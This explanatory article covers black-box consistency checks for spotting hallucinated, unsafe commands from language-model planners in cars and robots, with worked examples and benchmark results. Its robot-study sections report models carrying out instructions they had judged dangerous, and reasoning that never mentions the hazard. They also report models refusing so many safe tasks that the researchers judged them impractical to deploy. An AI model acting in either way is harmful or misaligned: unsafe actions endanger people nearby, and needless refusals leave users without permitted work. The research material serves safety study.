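# Detecting Hallucinated Unsafe Outputs from Language-Model Planners with Black-Box Consistency Checks

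## What is a hallucinated output when a language model plans or controls?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. In the early 2020s researchers began to connect such models to cars, robots and simulators, so that the model's output determines what the machine does next. A language model used this way is a planner, whether it issues a single driving command or draws up a list of errands. Language models also produce text that reads well but is wrong, an error usually called hallucination. When the model is a planner rather than a chatbot, this error can cause a collision instead of just a false sentence.

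Black-box consistency checks are one family of detectors for such outputs, and they need only the model's text. They run the same question through the model several times, sometimes with small changes to the prompt, and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. How good that warning is depends on what counts as an error, which is harder to define for a planner than for a chatbot.

### From sensor readings to an action

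*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) is an early driving planner whose five steps are still a fair template. First, a program turns the sensor readings into English sentences that give the number of lanes, the car's position and the speeds of nearby vehicles. The planner then searches a memory of past scenes for the most similar ones, along with the reasoning that worked there. A prompt generator combines general instructions, these worked examples (few-shot examples) and the current description into one text. From this text, the model generates its reasoning and then a decision. Finally, a decoder turns the decision into an action, the car moves, and the loop starts again with new readings.

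How well a language model drives depends heavily on its prompt. In a highway simulator, the median run with an off-the-shelf 2023 model and no stored experiences lasted fewer than 5 decisions before a crash. With 40 stored experiences, it lasted more than 25 out of the 30 decisions in a complete run.

Language-model planners do at least three jobs: planning, control and prediction. *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell, 2024) surveys examples of each. Planning means breaking a task into steps. In SayCan, a robot system, the model receives a request in words and picks one skill after another from the robot's list until the task is done. Control means choosing the immediate command. MTD-GPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, predicts a car's next action at intersections without traffic lights. Prediction means forecasting what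 others will do. Keysan and colleagues turned a bird's-eye view of traffic into a text about each vehicle's past path and had a language model extend the paths. A wrong forecast doesn't move a vehicle directly, but another module will use it to decide how to move.

### A car 9.70 metres behind another

One moment of simulated driving makes the rest easier to follow. Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, adapted DiLu's prompt generator to study planners under reworded prompts and failing sensors, and they print one such moment in full. The planner's car is in the third of four lanes, doing 24.78 metres per second (about 89 km/h). The car ahead in the same lane is 9.70 metres further on and doing 19.48. If both hold their speed, the time to collision is the distance divided by the closing speed:

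$$\frac{584.70-575.00}{24.78-19.48}=\frac{9.70}{5.30}\approx 1.8\ \text{seconds}$$

The real margin is probably about half that. Farama's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior* sets the standstill spacing that drivers want at 5 metres plus one car length, which suggests that distances are measured between the same point on each car, not from bumper to bumper. Farama's *Kinematics* gives a default car length of 5.0 metres, so the gap between bumpers would be 4.70 metres and would close in 0.9 seconds. Farama's *Highway* gives a default rate of one decision per second, so a planner that holds its speed here may collide before its next decision.

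The same source code offers a second yardstick, the rule by which the surrounding simulated drivers choose their following distance. Its default values and the two speeds in this scene give

$$10 + 1.5\times 24.78 + \frac{24.78\times 5.30}{2\sqrt{3\times 5}}\approx 64\ \text{metres}$$

against an actual 9.70. The planner can still get out of it. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the comfortable limit in that driver model, would remove the closing speed within 2.8 metres.

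The prompt describes the five nearest cars, gives three worked examples and asks the model to end with one number: 0 for a left lane change, 1 to idle (stay in lane at the current speed), 2 for a right lane change, 3 to accelerate or 4 to decelerate. Chakraborty and colleagues reproduce a response from Llama 3.2, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. The arithmetic in the response is correct, giving a distance of 9.70 metres and a speed of 5.30 metres per second. The next sentence is "This distance is safe." A few lines later, the response describes the same 9.70 metres as shorter than a preferred following distance of 30 metres, and it ends with 4, the number for decelerating.

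The sentence about safety appears to be copied from one of the study's worked examples, which uses the same words where the gap is 25.07 metres. The car never receives this text, because a pattern-matching rule extracts the 4 and discards everything else. If the rule finds no valid action, the program sends the response back to the model and asks for the number alone. This second model call adds another chance of error between the reasoning and the car's action.

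### Samples, temperature and access

The same prompt can produce a different number next time. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every candidate token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws from them:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how often the model picks less likely candidates. If two candidates have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent at $T=1$, they have 64 and 36 percent at $T=0.7$, and 88 and 12 percent at $T=0.2$. Each complete answer drawn this way is a sample. Since a planner usually writes several sentences of reasoning before choosing an action, one different word early on can lead to a different action. Chakraborty and colleagues ran their models at $T=0.7$. Besides Llama, they used DeepSeek-R1 14B, Dolphin 3.0 8B and Qwen 3.0 8B, all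 small open models well behind the strongest models of 2026.

The methods a detector can use depend on how much of the model it can access. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal states. Grey-box access includes the token probabilities but not the internals. SayCan needs grey-box access because it multiplies the model's probability for each skill by the estimated chance that the robot can carry it out. Black-box access provides only the text the model produces. Many commercial services offer only black-box access, and Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell cite the ChatGPT web page as an example.

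Black-box methods therefore work on almost any model, but they are less precise than grey-box methods. Suppose a model answers with an action number alone and gives a harmful one 10 percent of the time. A grey-box tester can read that 10 percent from the model's output probabilities. A black-box tester who draws five samples will see no harmful action in 59 percent of attempts ($0.9^5$).

### Two numbers for judging a detector

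A detector gives each output a score, and a higher score means the output is more suspect. How well the scores work is usually summarized by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

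Suppose a detector gives two failures scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The failure scores higher in five of the six failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. To act on the scores, someone must also choose a threshold. At a threshold of 0.45, the detector catches one of the two failures and wrongly flags one of the three successes, so its false positive rate is one third.

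For a machine that makes a decision every second, even a 5% false positive rate means an average of three false alarms a minute on a quiet road. The meaning of an AUROC also depends on which event is being predicted. The AUROC that Chakraborty and colleagues report, for instance, measures how well their method predicts that a model's samples will disagree, not how well it predicts a crash.

### A definition that fits decisions

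Most research on hallucination concerns question answering, where a hallucination is a claim that the facts contradict. Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell found this too narrow for machines that act. They define a hallucination as a plausible-looking output that "conflicts with constraints or deviates from desired behavior in actual deployment", or that is irrelevant to the task. Any one of these three faults is enough. A command for a robot arm to reach through a table breaks a constraint. A command that steers a car into the one beside it deviates from desired behaviour, although the manoeuvre is physically possible. Their example of irrelevance is answering a request for a pasta recipe with a song to play while cooking.

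The developer chooses the constraints for each task. For question answering, the constraint might be agreement with a database of facts; for planning, that the robot can carry out each sub-task; and for control, that the commanded action is possible. The survey usually uses "consistency" to mean agreement with these constraints, but also uses it to mean agreement among several samples, for methods that look for contradictions between a model's answers instead of consulting a database of facts. Plausibility, the fourth part of the definition, excludes very few planner outputs, because a wrong action number looks just as plausible as a right one.

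*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, only for outputs that imply something false about the world. Under this definition, a model that has its facts right but picks a bad action has made a planning error. In the highway scene, a response that correctly gives the gap as 9.70 metres and then accelerates is a hallucination for Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell but a planning error for Liu and colleagues. The Llama response sends the right action to the car but contains a false claim about a safe distance, so Liu and colleagues would have to count it as a hallucination.

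The narrower definition is better for an engineer who has to repair the model, because false beliefs and bad choices need different remedies. The broader one makes more sense for a monitor that must allow or block a command within a second, since either kind of error can crash the car.

### No answer key

Most planner outputs have no reference text to check them against, whereas a summary has its source document and a question like "who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature?" has an answer that can be written down in advance. One reason is that the right action depends on the state of the world at that instant, which a fixed list of correct answers cannot capture. Liu and colleagues give the example of a game in which the claim that the agent can see an object is true only if the agent has already picked up a lamp.

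Another reason is that several answers may be acceptable. In the highway scene, decelerating is good, while accelerating and idling are bad. Moving to the left lane is also bad, because a slower car is only 7.64 metres ahead there. Moving to the right lane is arguable, because the next car there is 23 metres ahead but 8 metres per second slower, so the move would delay the same problem by perhaps a second.

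Errors can also involve the history of a task. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test suite for language-model agents, sorts hallucinated actions by whether they are unfaithful to the instructions, the record of earlier steps, or the current observations. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), on industrial workflows that several agents share, describes references to earlier results that never existed. Each such step can look fine alone, and the error shows only in the trajectory, the full sequence of actions and observations. Another of the paper's categories can be detected only by someone who knows the prescribed workflow.

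A test of consequences replaces the answer key. In *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, Soh and Lim (2026) write this test as a function $f_{\text{phys}}(s,a)$, which equals 1 if carrying out action $a$ in state $s$ respects the physical and environmental constraints, and 0 otherwise. An action hallucination is any action with a value of 0. A plan hallucination is a sequence that contains such an action or fails to reach the goal, so a plan that takes a robot to the wrong room is a hallucination even if every action in it respects the constraints.

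In a simulator, a program can apply this definition by running the action and observing the result. On a real road, nobody can try the action first, and the true state $s$ is unknown because the system has only sensor readings. Consistency checks are appealing mostly because they work without known correct answers or a simulator and need only more samples from the model.

### Hallucinated, unsafe, uncertain

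Disagreement between samples measures uncertainty, or something close to it, but the goal is to prevent harm. Much writing on the subject conflates the two under the word "hallucination", although uncertainty, hallucination and harm do not always occur together in practice.

If a planner outputs "accelerate" in five of ten samples for the highway scene and "brake" in the other five, the accelerating answers are hallucinated and unsafe, and the disagreement reveals the problem. If all ten samples are "accelerate", the answers are just as wrong and dangerous, but a consistency check finds no disagreement. Chakraborty and colleagues look for both inconsistent predictions and consistent predictions that lead to critical failures, but only the first kind of planner failure shows up as disagreement.

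The opposite mistake is to take harmless variety for error. In an example from Soh and Lim, a robot has to reach a microwave on the far side of a kitchen island. It can go left or right. A planner that picks each route half the time is as uncertain as a coin, and every one of its plans works. (Averaging the two routes would send the robot into the island, so a system that merges its samples can turn two good plans into a bad one.)

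Hallucinated outputs can be harmless too. Liu and colleagues describe a web agent that tries to click a "Submit" button on a payment form whose only buttons read "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent has invented the button, so the click probably does nothing.

"Uncertain" can describe a response that admits doubt or a model whose answers vary between samples. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) restricts hallucination to confident errors, meaning wrong responses that contain no admission of doubt. The paper re-evaluated 14 recent detection methods on two language models, using questions with known answers, and found that the detectors flagged openly doubtful responses more often than confident wrong ones. It did not test planners, which may be worse off in one respect because the highway prompt demands a single unambiguous number. A model that would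 have written "I am not sure" in a conversation cannot do so there, so a black-box tester can observe any doubt only as variation between samples.

Whether an unsafe output counts as hallucinated can depend on the definition. Suppose a camera misses a car in the next lane, so the text description shows the lane as empty and the planner moves over. This is a hallucination under the definition of Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell, because the lane change causes a collision in actual deployment. *Beyond Final Answers* defines the term by what the evidence, the background knowledge and the agent's role warrant, so the lane change would not count, because it was reasonable given the evidence in the prompt. Drawing more samples from the same prompt would not expose the error, because the prompt doesn't mention the car.

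## Why are hallucinated outputs dangerous in vehicles, robots and critical networks?

In a conversation, a person usually reads a false statement before it does any damage, and can doubt it, look it up or ask again. A planner's output normally goes to a program instead. In the highway simulator that Chakraborty and colleagues used, the car carries out a wrong action number just as it would a correct one.

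*Physical Agentic AI* (2026), a study of language models that direct crews of robots, injected eight faults into a simulated system to test how far bad commands would get. When nothing checked the commands, all eight got past the planning software and six made a robot move. When a conventional program checked each command before execution, it rejected all eight.

Once a machine has moved, the effects may be impossible to undo. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at the robotaxi company Waymo, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), "There is no click reboot or reload or refresh [in] physical AI."

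Hallucinated outputs can cause harm in computer networks in the same way. Researchers are testing language models as planners for responding to network attacks. If such a planner ordered the wrong server offline, a hospital could lose access to its patient records for an hour. Unlike a collision, the shutdown can be reversed, but some of the harm it causes may be permanent.

### One wrong forecast, two seconds later

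Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 30 metres behind another car travelling at 20 metres per second. The driver ahead has just started braking for a queue, at 5 metres per second squared. A language model reads a description of the scene and forecasts that the car ahead will hold its speed. It therefore plans to stay in lane for now and overtake in a few seconds, and it gives the command to idle.

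To avoid a crash, the planner's car must stop within the gap plus the other car's stopping distance, which is 40 metres. If it reacts at once, it has to brake at

$$\frac{25^2}{2\times(30+40)}\approx 4.5\ \text{m/s}^2$$

which is hard braking, but within what ordinary tyres can deliver. Each second of idling makes the problem harder:

| Time since the forecast | Gap | Speed of the car ahead | Braking needed |
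|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | 20 m/s | 4.5 m/s² |
| 1 s | 22.5 m | 15 m/s | 6.9 m/s² |
| 2 s | 10 m | 10 m/s | 16 m/s² |

The last figure is more than one and a half times the acceleration of gravity, and ordinary tyres can't deliver it. A planner that decides once a second therefore has one chance to correct its mistake by braking, and it starts from a worse position than it would have without the mistake. At the next prompt, the gap is 22.5 metres and closing at 10 metres per second. If the car had braked at 5 metres per second squared from the start, the gap would have been 25 metres and closing at 5 metres per second.

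Tests on recorded drives, called open-loop tests, miss this effect because the recording continues the same way whatever the planner does. In a closed-loop test, each action changes what the planner sees next.

### Where the models are already at work

Many of these systems use images as well as text. A vision-language model takes in both and produces text. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, produces movements.

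According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's commercial robotaxis use a vision-language model to give other software "hints" about unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. The company considers such models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to work alone. A separate safety layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

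The Chinese carmaker XPENG gives its model a more direct role. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reports a full commercial release in September 2026. Internet Info Agency (2026) describes the model as going straight from vision to action without a language step, so a consistency check would have no text to compare. XPENG's Master Agent is closer to a language-model planner because it breaks spoken requests into tasks. Leikeji reports that drivers can use it to make the car stop or park, so a misread request could become a manoeuvre. XPENG's robotaxi is at an earlier stage. S&P Global's *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou* reports that pilot operations will come first, with fully autonomous service planned by 2027.

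In January 2026, the chip company Nvidia announced Alpamayo, a family of driving models that reason in steps. Electrek reported that it would power driver assistance, starting with Mercedes-Benz. The Mercedes system steers, accelerates and brakes, but Trend Hunter's *Mercedes And Nvidia Launch Alpamayo Based AI Driving Suite* notes that the human driver stays in charge. The driver sees only what the car does, not the model's output, and has to react in time. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* lists mostly offline jobs for the later Alpamayo 2 Super, such as training smaller models and labelling recorded scenes.

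In robotics, VLAs were practically the industry standard from mid-2024 to mid-2026, according to Gasgoo's *VLA Still in Play, WAM Yet to Take Hold* (2026). Gasgoo's *Are Automakers' "Competitors" About to Change?* (2026) reports that carmakers' robots already haul battery cells in factories and greet customers in showrooms. Household robots that take their plans from a language model are further from the market, and researchers study them mostly in simulators.

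### The case for using them anyway

Engineers design conventional systems for the situations they expect. When a new situation causes trouble, they can add a rule or retrain the system, but the new rule may conflict with an old one, and retraining can erase earlier skills. *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* argues that there will always be situations nobody considered. Language models have learned from text about almost everything, so they may cope with a situation that no engineer wrote a rule for.

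Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes beside it may be physically clear, so a system that looks only for free space would drive past, but a language model can supply the reason to turn around.

The argument is plausible, but direct evidence is harder to find. The survey describes an early test in which GPT-4V, a 2023 model, recognised dangerous traffic scenes and recommended more cautious driving, but had trouble reading traffic lights. Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. That figure covers the whole system, including its lidar, maps and safety layer, so it doesn't isolate the language model's contribution.

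### Driving answers from a black image

A model used to interpret strange scenes should base its answers on the images. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 vision-language models do this. Its benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 question-answer pairs about driving scenes. The researchers asked the questions with clean images, with images corrupted in 15 ways, such as fog, motion blur and camera failure, and with completely black images.

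GPT-4o, the strongest model overall, did about as well without images as with them. On multiple-choice questions about how a nearby car or pedestrian was moving, it scored 59.0% with clean images and 59.5% with none. Human participants scored 93.3% with clean images. On open questions about what the car should do, another language model graded GPT-4o's answers at 75.75 out of 100 with images and 73.21 without. But the largest Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5% on the multiple-choice questions when the images were blacked out.

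A model can often guess an answer without seeing the image, because the question names a camera and a position in that camera's image. Guessing also works well on the dataset behind the benchmark, where about 78.6% of the answers on the car's own next movement are "going straight". Xie and colleagues reduced this imbalance before testing. One older model, LLaVA-1.5, answered "going ahead" under every kind of corruption, so asking it again would produce perfect agreement but no information about the road.

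DriveBench is limited as evidence about danger because its models date from 2024 or earlier, they answered questions about single frames, and no car moved. The researchers also favoured scenes that GPT-4o could interpret, which, if anything, would have raised that model's scores. Still, a fluent, sensible explanation of a driving decision does not prove that the model used the camera.

### Missing dishwashers and a cat by the microwave

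*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines household robots given instructions that don't fit the room. If someone asks a robot to put the knives in the dishwasher and there is no dishwasher, the planner may invent one. The robot could then put sharp knives in an empty cabinet or press buttons on a bare wall.

The team altered prompts from an existing robot benchmark to create 2,574 mismatches, then ran 12 models on them. In the hardest condition, every object needed for the task was missing, so the right response was no plan. In one of the two simulated environments, the share of nonexistent objects in GPT-4o's output rose from 1.0% on the original prompts to 36.8%. It rose from 2.1% to 14.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from zero to 6.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Plans that invented no objects could still be wrong, as when one model was told to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom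 that had none and turned on the shower instead.

*HEAL* scored written goals, not movements, and its models are now old. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested current models in a closed loop. Twelve vision-language models controlled a simulated robot arm, choosing up to three simple movements at a time before seeing new images. In each of 91 scenes, carrying out the instruction would cause harm. Sometimes the danger is visible only in the image, as when the instruction is to close a microwave and a cat is in the path of the door. The simulator's state determined whether harm had occurred. In a separate test, the researchers asked each model whether the same instructions were risky.

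| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused because of the danger | Failed for another reason | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 4.0% | 39.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 1.8% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 4.0% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 93.8% | 2.9% |

So even the best models of late 2026 often do things that they call dangerous when asked. In about half of the harmful runs across all twelve models, the agent's written thoughts never mentioned the victim or the hazard. The researchers chose every scene for its hazard, so these harm rates don't apply to an ordinary kitchen. Because the simulator has no heat or breakage, "harm" means that the robot reached a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. Consistency checks depend on whether an agent would make the same choice again, and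 the results don't show this because each agent ran only once per instruction.

The first column is also some of the best evidence in favour of language models. Most of them identified the problem with a cat beside this particular microwave, although nobody had trained them on that scene. They are better at judging a scene than at acting in it, which favours Waymo's arrangement, where the model advises and a separate system drives.

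### What a hundred clean runs leave open

Qwen3-VL-235B has by far the lowest harm rate in the table, mostly because it could rarely complete the task. A single average hides this, and it can also hide severe failures.

Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, gave five language models a fire-evacuation question 100 times each. In the hard version, the person in the burning building mentions important thesis materials in the lab. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the person to the exit 67 times, to a professor's office, where the materials were, 32 times, and to a server room not mentioned in the scenario once. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose the exit every time. At these rates, five answers from the newer model would include at least one disagreement 86% of the time, so repeated sampling would probably have exposed its problem.

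GPT-5 also scored 100 out of 100. That still leaves room for a lot of failures. If a model's true failure rate were 3.6%, it would have a 2.5% chance of getting through 100 runs without one:

$$1-0.025^{1/100}\approx 0.036$$

Han and colleagues report a perfect score over 100 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 96.38% to 100%. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million would take about 3.7 million runs without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to one prompt about one fire, because all 100 runs used the same text.

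Small error rates also add up quickly when a planner makes decisions continuously. At one decision a second, a planner that is right 99.9% of the time makes 3.6 wrong decisions an hour. Most of them may be harmless, but a needless lane change lowers the success rate as much as a collision does.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

A detector makes two kinds of mistake, and they rarely cost the same. If it misses a dangerous command, the cost may be a life. If it stops a good command, the cost is usually a delay. Write $M$ for the cost of a missed alarm, $F$ for the cost of a false one, and $p$ for the probability that an output is unsafe. Stopping the output is the cheaper choice when $pM > (1-p)F$, which is the same as

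$$p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a missed alarm costs 1,000 times as much as a false one, the system should stop at any risk above about 0.1%.

That threshold is so low that most alarms will be false. Suppose one output in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Then only about one alarm in 57 is real. A false alarm can make a car brake for no reason on a motorway and cause a crash behind it, and people who hear constant false alarms tend to ignore or disable the system.

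Recent robot studies therefore report both safety violations and needless refusals. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), which tests language models that supervise humanoid robots working near people, counts both as failures. With simulated sensor readings, Gemini 2.5 Flash had no violations in five runs but averaged 40.6 other "behavioral issues" per run. Qwen3 8B, a small local model, had 156 violations over five runs.

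*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) compared its gate, SafeGate, with language models doing the same job on 230 robot tasks. SafeGate approved 92.8% of the safe tasks and none of the unsafe ones. The language models also approved no unsafe tasks, but they rejected so many safe ones that the researchers judged them impractical to deploy. The models that scored high for spotting risk in the household tests may also be overcautious. Chang and colleagues asked for those judgments only about hazardous scenes, so the scores don't measure how often the same models would object to a safe action, such as closing a microwave with no cat nearby.

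## How can disagreement between repeated answers reveal an error?

A monitor that stops dangerous commands without stopping too many good ones needs a score for each output. Consistency checks get that score by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two unfinished sentences to explain why this can work. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about Messi puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many professions, so its answer will probably be wrong, and the next sample will probably give a different wrong answer.

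A model tends to repeat its answer when it has learned a fact and change it when it is guessing. A consistency check therefore treats repetition as a sign of knowledge. Repetition doesn't prove that the model knows the answer, because it can also repeat a falsehood, but changing answers are still a useful warning.

### From five answers to one decision

The check starts by sending one prompt to the model N times. The temperature has to be above zero, because at zero the model gives practically the same answer every time. Take the highway scene again, with a slower car 9.70 metres ahead, and suppose that five samples come back as decelerate, decelerate, decelerate, idle and accelerate. (These five answers are invented for illustration.)

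A program then groups the answers that mean the same thing. This is trivial when the answers are action numbers, which match if they are equal, but it is the hardest part of the method when the answers are sentences.

The groups then have to become a score. The simplest one is the exact match rate, which Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, recommend for tasks with a unique short answer. It takes one answer $y$, usually the one the system is about to use, and counts how many of the $m$ other answers $\tilde y_j$ are identical to it:

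$$\text{EMR}(y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[y=\tilde y_j]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. If the car is about to decelerate, two of the four other answers match, so the rate is 0.5. If it is about to accelerate, none match, so the rate is 0. The rate measures agreement, so subtracting it from 1 gives a disagreement score.

In the last step, Bouchard and Chauhan predict a hallucination whenever the agreement falls below a threshold. A threshold of 0.3 would let the car brake but block the acceleration, and a threshold of 0.6 would block both.

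A disagreement threshold works only at the temperature it was chosen for. In the earlier example, lowering the temperature from $T=1$ to $T=0.2$ turned a 60–40 split into 88–12. Two samples would then differ 21% of the time instead of 48%, even though the model has the same information about the road.

### SelfCheckGPT and the invented biographies

Manakul and colleagues built SelfCheckGPT to find false sentences in longer texts. The model writes a main answer and then N further samples, and the method measures how well the samples support each sentence of the main answer. They tested five ways of measuring support. The first compares word meanings, the second generates quiz questions and answers them from the samples, and the third looks for words that are rare among the samples. The fourth uses a small classifier trained to recognise contradictions. The fifth asks a language model whether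 each sample supports the sentence, yes or no.

In the fifth version, a "yes" counts as $x^n=0$, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The score for a sentence is the average over the samples:

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}x^n$$

For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individual people, and generated 20 further samples for each at a temperature of 1. Human annotators judged all 1,908 sentences in the original passages and found errors in 73% of them.

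Manakul and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking scores 73.0 out of 100 on this measure, about the share of sentences that are false. Asking a language model whether the repeated answers supported each sentence scored 93.4, and the contradiction classifier scored 92.5. GPT-3's own token probabilities, which require grey-box access, reached 87.5 at best. The task was harder in passages that were only partly invented, where the best version scored 53.2 at picking out the wholly false sentences, against 29.7 for a random ranking.

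In one side experiment, cutting the samples from 20 to 4, which would save a planner time, lowered the correlation with human judgments of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76. In another, replacing the samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the correlation to 0.86. A model's other answers are therefore a fairly good substitute for a reference text, but a real reference is better when one exists.

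### Counting meanings instead of words

If ten answers say "slow down", "brake gently", "reduce speed" and so on, a program that compares exact wording counts ten different answers. To address this, *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it into a detector. Two answers go into the same group if each one implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes that judgment. If $P(C)$ is the probability that an answer falls into group $C$, the semantic entropy is

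$$\text{SE}=-\sum_{C}P(C)\log P(C)$$

Semantic entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread across different meanings. Suppose six of the ten driving answers mean "slow down" and four mean "keep going". The semantic entropy is then 0.67 (using natural logarithms). If all ten were worded differently and each wording were counted separately, the entropy would be 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

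The standard version computes $P(C)$ by adding the probabilities of the word sequences in each group, so it needs grey-box access. The discrete version uses the share of samples in each group, 0.6 and 0.4 in this example. Grouping also uses only the text, so the discrete version is a black-box method. Farquhar and colleagues needed it for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time, and found that on other models it performed about as well as the standard version.

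The main test of semantic entropy used ten samples per question, five question sets ranging from trivia to elementary mathematics, and six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all from 2023. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning reached 0.69, as did a classifier trained on the models' internal states. Most of the gain over plain entropy came from ignoring differences in wording.

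The grouping can also go wrong. One model, when asked when a television service launched, answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The method treated these as different meanings and raised a false alarm. How finely to divide answers depends on the task, and there is no general rule for it.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model names the right target of the cancer drug sotorasib in some samples and a wrong one in others. Their method does not cover errors that a model learned from bad training data and repeats.

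### Weaker results in the 2026 benchmarks

These early results came from researchers testing their own methods, each with different models and questions. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared 16 detectors under the same conditions. Its 17 datasets cover question answering, summaries, mathematics, code and tool use, and its main results come from four small open models from 2024 and 2025. Every method that compares samples used the same five samples, drawn at a temperature of 1, and GPT-4o-mini judged which answers were correct.

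On average, the black-box methods had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.68, depending on the model. Comparing samples usually worked better than asking the model how confident it was. On Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, the three sample-based methods scored 0.68 to 0.69, while stated confidence scored 0.58.

The tool-use task is the closest thing in the benchmark to planning. The model has to call a software function with the right arguments, so its output is a structured command. Here are the AUROC figures for five of the detectors:

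| Detector | What it needs | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT, word similarity | Text of five samples | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction classifier | Text of five samples | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the answer's tokens are) | Token probabilities | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
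| SAPLMA (trained classifier) | Internal states and labelled answers | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Sampled answers carry information about wrong commands, but considerably less than the model's internal states do. Perplexity needs only one answer and still beat the sample-based methods on three of the four models. The version of SelfCheckGPT that uses a contradiction classifier did much better than the word-similarity version on GPT-3's biographies but worse on tool calls, perhaps because the classifier's training on ordinary sentences doesn't help much with function names and arguments.

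Semantic entropy did worse in OpenHalDet than in its original test by Farquhar and colleagues. Its average AUROC on question answering was between 0.59 and 0.66, compared with 0.79 in the original. OpenHalDet used newer models, half as many samples and some multiple-choice questions, so the drop has no single obvious cause.

Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested four very small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, again with five samples. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.64, and asking the model to evaluate its own answer had 0.69. Oddly, semantic entropy gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than incorrect ones. Cherif pooled questions from three fields whose hallucination rates differed by a factor of up to 37, so the pooled figures may partly reflect which field a question came from. The inversion is still a practical problem, because noticing it and reversing the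 score takes labelled answers, and the main appeal of consistency checks is that they need none.

### Votes for an action

A planner that must choose from five actions spares the tester the problem of grouping sentences. Chakraborty and colleagues draw five samples for each prompt and treat them as votes. Let $A$ be the set of possible actions, $C_a$ the number of votes for action $a$, and $N$ the number of samples. One of their scores is the Shannon entropy of the votes:

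$$H=-\sum_{a\in A}\frac{C_a}{N}\log\frac{C_a}{N}$$

This is discrete semantic entropy with each action as its own group. Their other score, action diversity, is a product:

$$D=\eta\prod_{a\in A}\left(1-\frac{C_a}{N}\right)$$

The constant $\eta$ scales the result to range from 0 to 1. If one action gets all the votes, its factor is zero, which makes the product zero. An action without votes adds nothing to the entropy and contributes a factor of 1 to the diversity.

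For the five invented samples, with three votes to decelerate and one each to idle and accelerate, the entropy is

$$H=-(0.6\log 0.6+0.2\log 0.2+0.2\log 0.2)\approx 0.95$$

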